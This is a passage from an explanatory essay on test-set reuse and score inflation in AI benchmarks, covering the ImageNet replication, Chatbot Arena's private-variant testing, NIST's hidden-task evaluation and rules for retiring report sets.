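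The study did find traces of reuse. In many competitions, public and private scores differed by more than chance would produce, most clearly among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny difference is statistically detectable.

This is less reassuring for AI evaluators, because their task sets are often far smaller. Roelofs and colleagues set aside one competition with a large gap as an outlier, partly because its public set had only 90 examples. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is about the same size, with 89 tasks. In the SkillOpt experiment described earlier, reusing a set of 50 maths tasks produced nearly all of the apparent gain.

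In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then scored old and recent models on the new sets.

| Model and benchmark | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
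| AlexNet, ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| PNASNet, ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| Random features, CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| Best model, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |

The pattern of these drops doesn't fit severe overfitting. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from reuse, so they should have lost more, but they lost less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On average, each point gained on the original test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest images they had collected, models scored almost as high as on the original ImageNet test.

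*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains part of this resilience. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, which, among equally good models, reduces the overestimate that comes from picking the highest scorer by more than a third. By their calculation, accounting for similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models with the same guarantee, provided the models are fixed in advance.

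Similarity is probably only one of several causes. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder. Neither of these protects much against an automatic tuner that makes hundreds of small changes and keeps every one that raises the score.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Selective publication can inflate scores even if the tasks are always new. On Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test many variants privately and choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that Singh and several colleagues work for Cohere,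 whose models compete on the leaderboard.

To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations are less informative because its summary and main text conflict. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

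LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who picks the highest of many scores benefits from that noise. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena also said that any developer may submit as many private variants as it likes, if there is capacity.

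In another reply, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the organisers said they publish only the score of the model that the developer releases. A developer can still use the private scores to decide which model to release. If the published score then includes votes from the private test, it will tend to be too high, because luck in those votes may have helped the model get chosen. If it uses only votes cast after the choice, it doesn't have this bias, and any remaining advantage is real, at least for Arena users.

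According to The Decoder, LMArena considers it a good thing if private testing helps developers suit people's preferences. But the improvement may not extend to other uses. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the added data had little benefit on other tasks.

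"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every variant's score permanently and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Permanent publication is more important because it would let readers correct for the number of attempts. LMArena's September 2025 policy restricts the leaderboard to generally available models and promises a public log of changes to its methods. Readers can't tell from this restriction how many variants a developer tried first.

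### Tasks that nobody outside can see

NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July with a stricter arrangement. Outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, and developers submit models for NIST to run on them. NIST will publish each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets or subject areas. NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August, according to the programme's web page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

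This arrangement keeps the tasks out of training data, which is its stated purpose. It doesn't by itself prevent adaptive reuse, because Blum and Hardt's attack needs only scores. NIST's road map sets no limit on repeated submissions, so any limit would have to come from the evaluation plan or the participation agreement. NIST could easily publish how many times each developer has submitted. It could also give exact scores only for final submissions and pass or fail for the rest. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

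### When to retire a report set

Before first using the report set, an evaluator can set a limit on how much feedback to take from it. The table gives the maximum number of pass-or-fail answers that keeps the final score from being more than 5 or 10 points too high, at 95% confidence.

| Report tasks | Answers allowed, 5-point limit | Answers allowed, 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 1 |
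| 1,000 | 2 | 24 |
| 5,000 | 31 | 139 |

On 200 tasks, the limit is 8.7 points even if the tasks are used only once, so reusing them less cannot meet the stricter target. An exact score on 1,000 tasks uses as much of the budget as ten pass-or-fail answers. The final score doesn't count against the budget if the search ends there, but it does if it influences a later configuration.

The evaluator should retire the report set when any of these happens:

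- the budget runs out;
- someone involved in tuning reads the report tasks or the model's answers to them;
- the tasks may have entered a model's training data.

In the first two cases, the old tasks can join the tuning set. Their replacements should come from the same collection effort. Recht and colleagues suggest that the ideal would have been to collect a larger set at the start, split it at random and keep part of it hidden for years. Their attempt to recreate ImageNet shows that a new set can be more than ten points harder despite careful copying, which makes old and new scores impossible to compare.

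The budget is strict, given how little overfitting the Kaggle study found. An evaluator with a large reserve can use a report set for longer and check it for inflation, but this gives up the guarantee. The check compares the current configuration with a baseline that has stayed unchanged since the report set's first use.

| Configuration | Old report set | Reserve set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged baseline | 50% | 47% | 3 points |
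| Current configuration | 62% | 55% | 7 points |

The baseline's drop reflects a difference in difficulty between the sets, or chance. The other four points estimate the inflation from reuse. If each set has 1,000 tasks, and the difference between the two configurations on each task has a standard deviation of 45 points, this estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points. The evaluator therefore has good reason to retire the old set. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error would be 6.4 points, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing from the check. An evaluator with so few tasks should use each report set only once.
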